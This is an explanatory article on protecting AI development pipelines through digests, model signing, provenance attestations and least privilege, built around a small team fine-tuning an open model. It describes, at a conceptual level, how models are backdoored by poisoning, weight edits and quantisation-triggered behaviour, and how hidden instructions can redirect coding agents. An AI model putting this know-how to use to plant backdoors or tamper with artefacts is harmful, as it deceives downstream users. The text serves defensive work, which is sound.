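# Supply-chain security for AI development: least privilege, artefact integrity and provenance

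## The AI development pipeline and the ways it can be tampered with

Supply-chain security for AI development is the work of protecting the code, data, models and services that go into an AI system from changes its developers did not intend. A team that builds such a system writes only a small part of it and downloads or rents the rest, and every download or rental gives somebody outside the team a chance to alter the result. Security specialists developed most of the methods for ordinary software, where the main concern is code that one project borrows from another. AI projects also depend on models, datasets and specialised development platforms, according to *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of the security problems that developers of AI projects report.

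An *artefact* is any stored item that a development process consumes or produces, such as a package of code, a dataset, a model file, a container image or a configuration file. The Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks, in which somebody maliciously alters software before delivery, from vulnerabilities, which are usually flaws that developers leave in by mistake. Tampering is an attack in this sense, although attackers often get in through a vulnerability.

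### A small team and its suppliers

Suppose five engineers at an accounting software company want an assistant that answers customers' questions. They cannot afford to train a language model from scratch, so they download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its *weights*. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The engineers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a few thousand examples of good answers. Finally, they pack the fine-tuned model and the programs that run it into a *container image*, a single bundle that behaves the same way on any suitable server. Google (2025) describes much the same route, from large base model through fine-tuning to application, as typical for applications built on advanced models. A different team usually handles each stage, and sometimes a different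 company does.

The base model comes from a *registry*, a public or private store from which people download packages, images or models. Hugging Face is a popular registry for models, and PyPI is the main one for Python packages. The model's publisher, or anyone who steals the publisher's login or breaks into the registry, can change the file there without touching the engineers' own code. SLSA's *Terminology* explains that a registry links a package name to a particular file, and that the same name can point to different contents at different times. Whoever controls that link therefore decides which file people get the next time they request the package by name.

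To train the model, the engineers install perhaps a dozen Python packages, and each of these installs others. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that together cover every job from collecting data to serving a finished model, and found 11,508 packages. The dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. A team of five would run only a fraction of that stack, but the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++. Every package's maintainers can change it, and so can anyone who steals their upload credentials.

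Some of the training examples are the company's old support conversations, some come from a public dataset, and contractors write or grade the rest. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that the people who label data may mislabel it on purpose. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), anyone with write access to the data's storage could also tamper with it, as could the author of any compromised package that handles it before training. The base model's developer probably trained it on text from the open web. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that outsiders who come to host part of a web-scale dataset can change what a model learns without any access to the model.

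The engineers build the container from somebody else's base image, which already includes an operating system and the software for the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training. If they use the same image for training and serving, its publisher can change both environments with one update.

A *CI/CD pipeline* (continuous integration and continuous delivery) then automatically tests, builds and publishes the software. The engineers assemble theirs partly from build actions, which are ready-made steps that other people publish and can later change. The pipeline is attractive to attackers because it usually holds the credentials for publishing. Cesarano and Monperrus note that one such system may have access to package, model and container registries and to the servers that customers use. They also note that malicious code inserted there is published with valid signatures, because it comes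 from the legitimate system.

The team also rents cloud storage and computing, which the provider's administrators and anyone holding the team's cloud keys can reach. One contractor has access to the code repository. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification, cites a contractor at the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap who used such access to redirect money to themselves. The engineers use coding agents, which are language-model-based programs that read files, write code and run commands, often under the engineers' own logins. Jim Fan, an AI director at Nvidia, warned that a compromised agent could impersonate its user across all accounts, as The Decoder reported in *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*.

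The pipeline produces a cleaned dataset, training scripts and configuration files, test results, a set of fine-tuned weights and the finished container image. Instead of a full set of weights, the team may produce an *adapter*, a small file of adjustments that a program loads on top of the base model. Any of the five engineers can change these artefacts, and so can anyone who holds the pipeline's credentials. If the company's customers run the container on their own servers, the team is also a supplier. SLSA lists nine points of attack along such a chain, from a dishonest producer to careless settings at the user's end, and applies most of the list again to each dependency.

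### Three harms

A change to one of these artefacts can let an attacker steal credentials or weights, run malicious code on the developers' machines, or alter a model's behaviour. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) divides the consequences in nearly the same way, into code execution, data exfiltration and harmful outputs. One attack can have more than one of these consequences, but it helps to consider them separately because the defences differ.

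Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that prove to a service who is calling it. The accounting team's credentials include the token for publishing the container and the keys to the cloud account. Their theft matters mainly because of what the thief could do next, such as publishing a tampered version under the team's name. Malware collected credentials in both of the 2026 compromises of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI models, as Help Net Security reported in *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) and *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Attackers also target model weights. The base model in the example is already public, but the fine-tuned version is the company's own and may contain details from customers' conversations.

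Theft often relies on malicious code, which can also delete files, spread to other machines or alter the training data. A package can run code when a developer installs it or when a program loads it. Google notes that model files can also run code of an attacker's choosing, because attackers can exploit the format in which some programs save models. An engineer who opens such a file expecting only a table of numbers would run the attacker's code without realising it.

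An altered model may contain no malicious code. An attacker can produce one by *poisoning*, which means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, or by editing or retraining the weights and publishing the result. Either method can leave a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The accounting assistant might answer every question correctly until a customer mentions a certain supplier, and then give the attacker's bank details for payment.

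The software around a backdoored model can keep working normally. In simplified form, one layer of a model multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*. An attacker could replace *W* with *W + D*, choosing *D* so that *Dx* is close to zero for ordinary inputs and large for inputs containing the trigger. The new table has the same dimensions and takes up the same space, so the software that serves the model does the same arithmetic in the same time and raises no error. A malware scanner that searches for code finds none, and a quality test whose questions lack the trigger returns the usual score. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* recounts a demonstration in which researchers at Mithril Security altered an open model to give false historical facts on particular prompts. The model still passed benchmarks and answered normally in most other contexts.

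### What differs from ordinary software

Part of the difference is size. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, while a typical Python package takes up a few megabytes or less. Google and its partners built a library for signing models partly to handle files that large.

Tampering is harder to spot in model weights than in code. If somebody adds a line to the team's training script that sends passwords to an unknown server, a colleague can see it by comparing the old and new versions. Comparing weights before and after a full fine-tuning run would show changes to nearly all of the numbers, whether or not anyone had tampered with the run. Researchers have methods for finding some backdoors in weights, but nobody can review weights as they would review source code. Google's description of models as an "uninspectable collection of weights" is therefore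 only slightly too strong.

An outsider also cannot always check a model by training it again. A second party can build much ordinary software from the same source and get a bit-for-bit identical file, so any difference is a reason to investigate. Training seldom repeats this exactly, because computers round the results of additions, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and GPUs do not always add in the same order. These small differences grow over millions of steps. Common training frameworks have settings that can make a small run on one machine repeat exactly, though usually more slowly, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the case for small runs when they conclude that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. But the accounting team could not use those settings to check its base model, because somebody else trained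 it on a far larger cluster and probably on data that the team has never seen.

A model can also be derived from several others. Developers merge models by averaging the weights of two or more, and they distil a model by training a smaller one to imitate a larger one's answers. If the team's base model was merged from three others, its history includes the training data and storage of all three. An adapter adds another kind of dependency because it works properly only on the exact base model it was trained for. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, no dependency specification records that link.

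### The controls, and the evidence about them

Several controls against tampering use a *digest*, a short fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. If the file changes, so does the digest. The team can record the digest of its 16-gigabyte base model and check every later download against it. A *signature*, made with a private key, shows that the key's holder approved a given digest. An *immutable version* is a published version whose contents nobody can replace under the same name. *Pinning* means naming a dependency by exact version or digest, so that a later change at the source does not reach the team. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning all code dependencies and checking their digests. Many developers instead request container images by the label "latest", which the publisher can move to new contents at any time.

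Other controls are records. *Provenance* is the record of where an artefact came from: its inputs, the process that made it and who ran that process. An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artefact, such as which repository and build system produced it. A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, which SLSA compares to the ingredient label on food. An *AI bill of materials*, or AIBOM, extends the list to models, datasets, training details and their origins. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which presents a tool for generating AIBOMs, finds that the file is tiny compared with the model it describes, even though it includes the model's digests.

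*Least privilege* means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task requires. Contractors who grade answers could write to one folder of the data store and would have no access to the code. The training job could read the base model but not publish anything. A coding agent would get no cloud keys unless its task required them.

How much each of these controls helps depends on where the attacker got in. Checking the base model's digest will reveal a swap made after the team first recorded the digest, but if the model was already poisoned by then, the digest will keep matching. Least privilege would not repair a poisoned model either, although it might stop malicious code in the same download from reaching the publishing token. Provenance may at most help the team find out later which dataset was responsible and which other models used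 it.

Five kinds of evidence bear on how well the controls work. In experiments, researchers do the tampering themselves and see what catches it. This shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Measurements of public registries and code repositories count signed models, pinned dependencies or malicious files, but they miss what companies keep private and any malicious files that nobody has detected. Incident reports describe what real attackers did, though the victim often writes the report, sometimes after the attacker has deleted the logs. Accounts from practitioners who run the controls depend on their candour and memory. Official requirements and advice, such as the joint guidance of eight countries' cyber-security agencies in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, set out what authorities expect of developers, but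 do not prove that developers comply or that complying would have stopped a particular attack.

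## What digests, signatures and immutable versions can prove

A harmful file can have a matching digest and a valid signature. Both can still be useful to the accounting team if it knows where the recorded digest came from and whose signature to expect.

### How a digest identifies a file

SHA-256, the most common hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, which programs usually display as 64 letters and digits. Two properties make it useful against tampering. *Second-preimage resistance* means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest. *Collision resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest.

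To swap the team's base model, an outsider has to match a digest that the team has already recorded, so the team relies on second-preimage resistance. Collision resistance matters when the attacker makes both files. Without it, a dishonest publisher could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, then send the harmless one to a reviewer and the harmful one to everyone else.

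Two files could also share a digest by accident. If digests behave like random numbers, any two files have a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, and *n* files form about *n*²/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair matches is therefore no more than about

*n*²/2 × 1/2²⁵⁶ = *n*²/2²⁵⁷

For a trillion files (*n* = 10¹²), this is 10²⁴ divided by 2.3 × 10⁷⁷, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴.

An attacker can search for a collision deliberately by computing the digests of many prepared files. A good chance of finding one would require about 2¹²⁸ digests, which would take around 100 billion years on a machine computing 10²⁰ a second. Matching one particular file by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. These estimates assume that SHA-256 has no flaw that makes the search faster. Researchers found such flaws in two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, and produced pairs of different files with matching digests,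 so neither function is safe against a dishonest publisher.

An attacker would probably rather change the recorded digest than attack the hash function. If the team copies the digest from the web page that offers the file, anyone who controls that page can replace both the file and the digest. The team could instead get the digest from the publisher through a separate channel.

### Manifests and Merkle trees

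A model is usually a directory of files. The team's base model might consist of four weight files of four gigabytes each, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. A signing tool writes a *manifest*, a list of every file's path and digest. The manifest for these six files would be less than a kilobyte. Hashing the manifest gives a single *root digest* for the whole directory.

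Changing one byte of the configuration file changes its digest, and therefore the manifest and the root digest. Adding, removing or renaming a file also changes the manifest and the root digest. The tool puts the manifest into a fixed order and layout before hashing it, because two computers might otherwise list the same files differently and compute different root digests.

A publisher could instead sign each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that users could then mix signed files from different releases. Last year's tokenizer and this year's weights would both pass the check, even though nobody had tested them together. In a demonstration, Red Hat used a manifest to sign an IBM model with two billion weights, then deleted the model's configuration file. Verification failed even though the weights were unchanged.

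A manifest protects only the files it lists. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documentation, the main model-signing library leaves out a few version-control files by default, and signers can exclude others. The documentation's example excludes the readme file, which is probably harmless. Excluding the template that formats users' messages for the model would be a mistake, because anyone could then edit it without invalidating the signature. The verifier has to apply the same exclusions as the signer, so a careful verifier will check what they are.

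Manifests become awkward for very large datasets. Suppose that a public dataset consists of a million files, or *shards*. A list of their digests alone would take up 32 megabytes, and a person who wanted to check one shard would need the entire list. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. As Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, describe it, a program hashes each shard, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats this until only one digest, the root, remains. With four shards A, B, C and D, the calculation is

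P = H(H(A) ‖ H(B))

Q = H(H(C) ‖ H(D))

root = H(P ‖ Q)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the program joins two digests end to end.

To prove that C belongs to the dataset, someone supplies H(D) and P. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the answer with a trusted root. To substitute a different shard, a forger would have to find a collision at one of these steps. Each doubling of the dataset adds only one digest to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for one shard among a million needs about 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

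The accounting team could use such proofs to check shards as they arrive at a rented server, without storing the whole dataset there. A successful check would show that the shard was in the dataset when somebody computed the root. The shard could still contain poisoned examples, and the training program could still skip some shards or read others twice.

### Names that move and versions that stay the same

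A digest helps only if the team's software requests an artefact by that digest. Suppose the build file requests a base image by the label "latest". On Monday the label points to an image whose digest starts with 3fa9. On Tuesday the publisher, or somebody with the publisher's password, moves the label to an image whose digest starts with c71e. The two days' builds contain different software, although the build file is the same. If the file had named Monday's digest, the download program would have fetched Monday's image or reported an error.

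Branch names in a code or model repository behave like "latest", because "main" usually refers to the most recent upload. A *commit identifier* refers to one fixed state of the repository, because the version-control program Git computes it from the contents.

Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that models often reach production servers unchecked, under names that can be reassigned to different files. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, an open-source system that runs models on clusters of servers. A security program may approve a model's name before a server starts, but the server downloads the files afterwards, when the name may point to different ones. Kliukovkin therefore proposes that the component that downloads the files check them against a pinned digest, and that the server refuse to start if they don't match. Hashing the files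 during the download added almost no time in Kliukovkin's tests. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. The proposal would still leave a smaller gap, because another program with access to the same storage could alter the files after the check.

Many teams pin a version number, such as 2.4.1, because it is easier to read than a digest. This works only if the registry makes its versions immutable. On such a registry, an attacker who steals a maintainer's upload token cannot put malware into 2.4.1 but can still publish it as 2.4.2. A pipeline whose settings accept "2.4 or newer" will then install the malware on its next run. Since 2.4.2 is immutable too, nobody can repair it, so the registry has to withdraw it and the maintainers have to publish a clean 2.4.3.

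A team that has pinned 2.4.1 avoids the bad release, but it also misses security fixes until somebody changes the pin. That person then has to decide whether to trust the new version, and comparing digests cannot help because a new version is supposed to have a different digest. The team also has to pin its packages' dependencies, or a later change to one of them will still reach it.

### Signing with a stored key

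A signature lets the team check new releases, whose digests it could not have recorded in advance. The publisher creates two matching keys, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. It then signs each release's manifest with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly produce a new one. Once the team has the right public key, it can check every later release that the publisher signs with the matching private key.

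NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way, as its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's *certificate*, a file that links a public key to a name. Users who follow the instructions download this certificate from the catalogue's own server, so an attacker who took over the catalogue could give a new user an altered model, a new signature and a matching certificate. A team that had already saved the real certificate, or that compared the downloaded one with a copy from elsewhere, would notice the substitution.

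NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the signing tool, which users download from PyPI like any other package. A tampered tool could report success for every model.

A stored private key can leak. Anyone who copies it can sign anything in the publisher's name on their own computer, and the publisher may never find out. A publisher that does find out must tell every user to stop trusting the key. Its genuine older signatures also become doubtful, unless a trusted record shows that it made them before the theft.

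The SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, is a poor example of this danger, although *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), uses it as one. The attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result itself. Guarding the key more carefully would not have prevented this.

### Signing without a stored key

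Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, offers a method that does not require publishers to keep a private key. Its developers call the method *keyless*, although the signer does use a key for a few minutes. It works as follows:

1. The signer's computer creates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer logs in to an *identity provider*, such as Google or GitHub. The provider issues an *identity token*, a signed statement that the signer controls a certain account. A CI/CD pipeline can obtain a token too, which identifies the pipeline and its code repository.
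3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new public key to the account. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The signer's computer signs the model's manifest and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and its time, and returns a proof that the entry exists. The signing program saves the signature, certificate and proof in a small file that the publisher distributes with the model.

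To verify the model, a program recomputes the manifest from the downloaded files and checks the signature against it. It also checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and that the log entry dates from the few minutes when the certificate was valid. The certificate expires long before most people download the model, but the log entry shows that the signer used it while it was valid.

The program then compares the signer's account and identity provider with those the user expects. For its Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to require the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and a named provider. This comparison is necessary because anyone with a suitable account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature, so a team that accepted all valid signatures would accept an attacker's. Requiring a named provider guards against a different provider issuing a token for an address its user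 does not control. The team also needs a trustworthy source for the expected address, since an attacker who writes the model's description can put their own address in it.

Keyless signing makes the security of the publisher's account more important, because anyone who takes over the account, or the pipeline that signs on the publisher's behalf, can sign for as long as they have access. The standard method also needs a connection to Sigstore's public services, so Kliukovkin expects isolated networks to use stored keys or ordinary certificates.

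The public log helps publishers notice such a takeover. IBM can search it for entries under its own address, and if nobody at IBM made one of the signatures, somebody has probably got into the account or Fulcio has issued a certificate by mistake. The attacker cannot simply avoid the log, because verifiers reject a keyless signature that has no entry. Investigators can later use the log to list everything the compromised account signed, and when, whereas a thief who signs with an ordinary stored key leaves no such list.

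Sigstore's operators would find it hard to hide an entry in its log. The log is a Merkle tree, so a short proof can show that it contains a given signature. Anyone who saved an earlier root can also check that the current log still includes all earlier entries in their original order.

The log works as a warning only if somebody watches it, and users may still download a malicious model before the publisher notices the entry. The log holds digests and signatures rather than models, so nobody can examine a suspicious model there. An attacker who signs under their own account creates no entry under IBM's identity for IBM to notice.

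### The OpenSSF specification and CoSAI's levels

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has turned these methods into a common format for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a signature file that stays separate from the model, so publishers do not have to alter the model's format. The file contains a manifest, a signature over the whole manifest, and the information needed to check that signature. The manifest lists digests of the weights, configuration files and tokenizers, so signing it protects those files too. Publishers can also list datasets in the manifest.

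A publisher can choose among several kinds of key:

- A *bare key* comes with no name attached, so the user has to know in advance whose it is.
- A *self-signed certificate* adds a name, but only the signer vouches for that name.
- A certificate from a company's own authority suits businesses that already run one.
- Keyless signing can use the public Sigstore service or a private copy.

Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, recommends Sigstore's keyless method because signers no longer have to guard keys or deal with leaks (*Signing the Future*, OpenSSF podcast interview, 2026). The group also supports the older methods because many organisations do not yet use Sigstore. Version 1.1 of the signing software, released around October 2025, added support for keys on hardware devices such as USB security keys.

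NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, and IBM signs Granite models. According to Maruseac, the model and dataset site Kaggle had also adopted signing by July 2026. Its upload software creates a signature and its servers check it. Automatic checking on the user's side is less advanced. Maruseac described a future in which PyTorch, a common framework for training and running models, would refuse to load a model whose signature fails. Kliukovkin found that people who run models on servers still mostly had to arrange the check themselves, although Red Hat distributes a tool that can check the signature before a model starts.

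NGC also displays a "Signed" badge, which saves users from checking the signature themselves but requires them to trust the website. In one of NVIDIA's example pages, the badge appears on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Checking the signature would confirm that NVIDIA published those files, but users would still have to trust NVIDIA that they match what Meta released.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. NVIDIA says it signs models just before publishing them, so its signatures cannot rule out an earlier change. CoSAI also recommends that users check a model immediately after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory.

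CoSAI divides signing into three levels of maturity. At level 1, *basic artefact integrity*, the publisher signs the model as a set of files, which the accounting team could do by adding one step to its pipeline. Level 2, *signature chaining and lineage*, adds signed links between a model and the artefacts used to make it, so a customer could trace the team's assistant back to the exact base model. At level 3, *structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration*, publishers also sign detailed statements about how they made and tested a model, and customers' systems use these statements to accept or reject the model automatically. A bank's system might, for instance, reject any model that lacks a signed test result.

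In 2026 the OpenSSF format was best suited to level 1. Each signature file can hold only one statement, so Maruseac expects a model with a long history to need tens of files. The working group wants version 2 to combine them. One proposal was to put each signed statement on its own line, but somebody could then delete an inconvenient line.

Signatures at levels 2 and 3 prove who made a statement, but the statement may be false. CoSAI responds that users can stop trusting a signer whose claims turn out to be untrue, but by the time they do, some of them will have used the model.

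### What a valid signature leaves open

Signing nearly eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, if every user checks the signature and knows whose to expect. CoSAI claims that it eliminates the risk completely, but the distributor still decides which signed files to deliver. Kliukovkin points out that somebody who controls the storage could supply an older release with a valid signature, or a different model signed by the same publisher. If the accounting team had fixed a serious fault in version 3 of its assistant, a customer might receive version 2 and the signature check would still succeed. The customer's software should therefore also check for the expected name and version. It should also reject a model with no signature, because an attacker who controls the storage can easily delete one.

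A signer may unknowingly sign a compromised model. If a contractor has poisoned some of the training examples, the five engineers will produce and sign a backdoored model without realising it, and the model will pass every check their customers run. A signature from a hijacked pipeline doesn't show that a release is safe either. The LiteLLM compromises of 2026 included a malicious release with a valid signature.

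Google argued in 2023 that signatures would expose attacks like Mithril Security's altered model, because the file would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. But the signature may lead only to a throwaway account. Maruseac says several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models, and some belong to researchers who uploaded malicious ones to show that a familiar name is not enough reason to trust a model. A user who doesn't know which account is Meta's could verify a signature from the wrong one and feel reassured.

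Files outside the manifest can also change what the user sees. A program around the model typically formats each question and may edit the answer before displaying it. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built an attack from such a program and its settings file without changing the weights. Signing those files too would reveal later edits, but not an attack that the signer had included from the start. Dhekne (2026) also notes in *Modelstamp* that a model file can remain identical while the software that loads it changes.

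People also often run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model onto a laptop, somebody *quantises* it, rounding its weights to fewer bits. The new file has a new digest, so the original signature does not cover it. Whoever made the smaller copy can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that this person could add a backdoor first and the signature would still be valid. To rule this out, a user would have to quantise the signed original in the same way and compare digests.

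Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its settings, needed to reproduce its files reliably. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai still managed to work out the missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision of each part. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors. They also found that a different compiler setting gave identical files on all the systems they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

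An exact match would still not prove that the model is safe. An attacker can design a model that behaves well until somebody quantises it. The original would have a valid signature and the quantised copy would match an independent rebuild bit for bit, but the copy would still be harmful.

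## What provenance records and bills of materials can prove

A model's signature covers the finished files but not the process that produced them. If the accounting team's customers want to know which code and data went into the assistant, they need a record of how the team produced it and a reason to believe that record.

### The in-toto attestation

The open-source project in-toto defines a common format for such records. Its attestations have two layers, which the documentation of DevGuard, a security tool, compares to a letter in an envelope. The envelope carries the signatures. The letter is a *statement* with four fields, according to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*:

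- The *type* gives the version of the statement format.
- The *subject* lists the artefacts that the statement concerns, each with a digest and, optionally, a name.
- The *predicate type* gives the kind of claim, such as build provenance or the result of a vulnerability scan.
- The *predicate* is the claim itself.

For a release of the team's container, the subject would be the container's digest and the predicate type would be SLSA build provenance. The predicate would identify the build service, the code repository and commit, and the *workflow* (a file in the repository that lists the pipeline's steps). It would also list the build's settings and at least some of the files the build downloaded.

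Software matches an attestation to an artefact purely by digest, so renaming the artefact makes no difference, and an attacker cannot move a genuine attestation to a different artefact. However, an attestation can list several digests of one file, made with different hash functions, and a single match is enough. An attacker with two files that share an MD5 digest could therefore fool a verifier that accepts MD5, even if the attestation also lists a SHA-256 digest.

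### What each SLSA level requires

Anyone, including an attacker, can write a statement in this format. SLSA's levels describe how hard the provenance is to forge. SLSA (2025) released the current version, 1.2, in November 2025. It has a Build track, which covers turning source code into a package, and a Source track, which covers changes to the source code.

At Build level 1, the producer must supply provenance that names the builder, the process and the main input. The provenance may be incomplete and unsigned, and SLSA's *Build* pages call it trivial to forge, so this level doesn't stop attackers. It does help against mistakes, such as an engineer releasing a container from a laptop that holds an unfinished change.

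SLSA Build level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the provenance. An attacker who replaces the container in the registry after the build has no matching provenance for the replacement. Someone who can run code during the build may still be able to forge provenance, and according to the SLSA specification this may be easy. The specification describes level 2 as a deterrent to people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

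At SLSA Build level 3, the build service must prevent one build from influencing another and keep the signing key away from any step that the user wrote. At level 2, a malicious Python package that runs during the team's build might copy the signing key and sign false provenance for other files. At level 3, it cannot reach the key or leave anything behind for the next build. It can still alter the container being built, and the malicious container will then have accurate provenance. SLSA has no combined level for an artefact and its dependencies, so a level 3 container can include packages and a base model that have no provenance.

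SLSA lists SolarWinds, where attackers compromised the build system, among the attacks its framework could have prevented. Level 3 would have made the break-in harder, but attackers who fully control a build service can sign provenance for anything. According to SLSA's verification advice, level 3 does not cover this case, and users should consider carefully which services they trust.

The Source track has four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system such as Git. Level 2 adds a permanent history with signed records of who changed what and when, which prevents anyone from changing that history unnoticed. At level 3, the system also enforces the organisation's own rules, such as requiring changes to pass certain tests. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch. That would stop a lone insider like the SushiSwap contractor, unless the second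 person overlooked the malicious line.

Two parts of level 4 fit AI projects badly. The system must display changes to text files in readable form, but SLSA only recommends this for other files. A reviewer who receives a new adapter will see that the file has changed and very little else. Organisations may also exempt from two-person review a *trusted robot*, which is an automated program that no one person can influence alone. A coding agent would be a poor candidate, because instructions hidden in a web page or a file can change what it does.

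### A verification policy for the assistant

Provenance protects nobody until somebody checks it against what they expected. Suppose that the company keeps its code in a repository called *ledger/assistant*, and that a workflow called *release* builds the container on a hosted service. Following the verification advice in SLSA's *Build* pages, a customer could write this policy:

1. The signature must come from the hosted build service.
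2. The subject must include the SHA-256 digest of the container that the customer downloaded.
3. The predicate type must be SLSA build provenance, version 1.
4. The builder must be one that the customer trusts at Build level 3.
5. The source repository must be *ledger/assistant*.
6. The workflow must be *release*, taken from a protected release tag.
7. The build settings must have the expected values, and any unfamiliar setting means rejection.
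8. A container without provenance means rejection.

SLSA designed these checks for an attacker who can start builds and publish to the registry but cannot change the real source repository. Such an attacker, who might have stolen the team's registry token, copies the team's code to *ledger-ai/assistant*, adds a line that forwards customers' questions to another server, and builds the result on the same hosted service. The service signs the provenance as usual. The signature is valid, the digest matches and the builder is the right one, so only rule 5 rejects the container. Customers are safer if they enter the expected name in the policy once than if they check it by eye at each release, when they could miss a lookalike. One of the LiteLLM compromises of 2026 involved a lookalike repository.

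The table lists other attacks and the rule that would reject each one.

| Attack | Rule that rejects it |
|---|---|
| Replace the container in the registry after the build | 2 |
| Build on the attacker's own computer and sign with the attacker's key | 1 |
| Build a copied repository on the trusted service | 5 |
| Run a test workflow from the real repository and publish its output | 6 |
| Run the real workflow with a setting that selects a different base model | 7 |
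| Delete the provenance | 8 |
| Persuade the team to accept a malicious change to the code | None |
| Poison the training examples before the build | None |

A customer who checked only the signature and the digest would accept the copied repository, the test workflow and the different base model, because all three come with genuine signatures from a trusted service.

The customer also needs a source for the expected values. SLSA describes one option, which is to accept the first release and raise an alarm if a later release has different provenance. This fails if the first release came from the attacker. Alternatively, the company can tell customers what to expect, preferably through a channel that no single employee can change. In some systems, such as that of the programming language Go, the package's name is the same as its source location, so the customer already knows which source to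 expect.

A registry can run these checks when somebody uploads a package, which protects every user. That does not help if an attacker later takes over the registry, so SLSA suggests that customers check again after downloading. Outside monitors can also check packages and publish the results, but their warnings are of little use unless somebody acts on them.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies the same idea to *agent cards*, the documents AI agents use to identify themselves to one another. A pipeline signs each card through Sigstore, and a program on the server cluster checks that the signature comes from the expected repository and workflow. Administrators can first run the program in an audit mode that logs failures and blocks nothing. Even after they turn blocking on, the program accepts unsigned cards so that teams can adopt signing gradually. While that exception remains,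 an attacker who can replace a card can evade the check by leaving out the signature.

### Extending the record to a model

The team can treat fine-tuning as a build whose output is a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights. The subject of the attestation is then the checkpoint's digest, and the predicate lists the digests of everything that went in. In shorthand, the attestation claims that

*c* = Train(*b*, *d*, *s*, *k*, *e*)

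where *c* is the checkpoint, *b* the base model, *d* the dataset, *s* the training code, *k* the configuration file and *e* the container image in which the training ran. For the dataset, the team can use the root digest of a Merkle tree. If the cleaned dataset has its own attestation, which lists the raw data and the cleaning script, a customer can follow the digests back from the checkpoint to the original sources.

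These digests stop anyone from later presenting a different dataset as the original. They do not show that the equation is true. A customer can hash the dataset and confirm that it matches *d*, but the training program might have read another file.

Provenance records are limited partly by who fills them in. A build service can record which repository and commit it used because it fetched them itself, but it may get the dataset's digest only from the team's script. SLSA also doesn't require the list of inputs to be complete, and its draft of version 1 asked builders to list dependencies only "if known". If a script downloads an extra file of examples halfway through training, that file could be missing from the record. The team could reduce this risk by cutting off the training job's internet access and having the service supply every input.

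The team would probably also train on rented GPUs outside its usual build service. The build service would then download the finished weights from cloud storage and pack them into the container. The service could issue accurate level 3 provenance for the packing, but customers would learn nothing from it about the training.

With ordinary software, a customer can often check a build by running it again and comparing digests. SLSA allows a later rebuild as a way to produce trustworthy provenance. A second training run, however, usually gives a slightly different checkpoint because of rounding, so the digests don't match. The customer could instead accept any checkpoint whose weights are close enough to the original's, but the tolerance would have to cover rounding differences that build up over the whole run, and an attacker might fit a backdoor within it. The attestation therefore remains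 the builder's claim, and the signature shows who made that claim.

### Repeating the training

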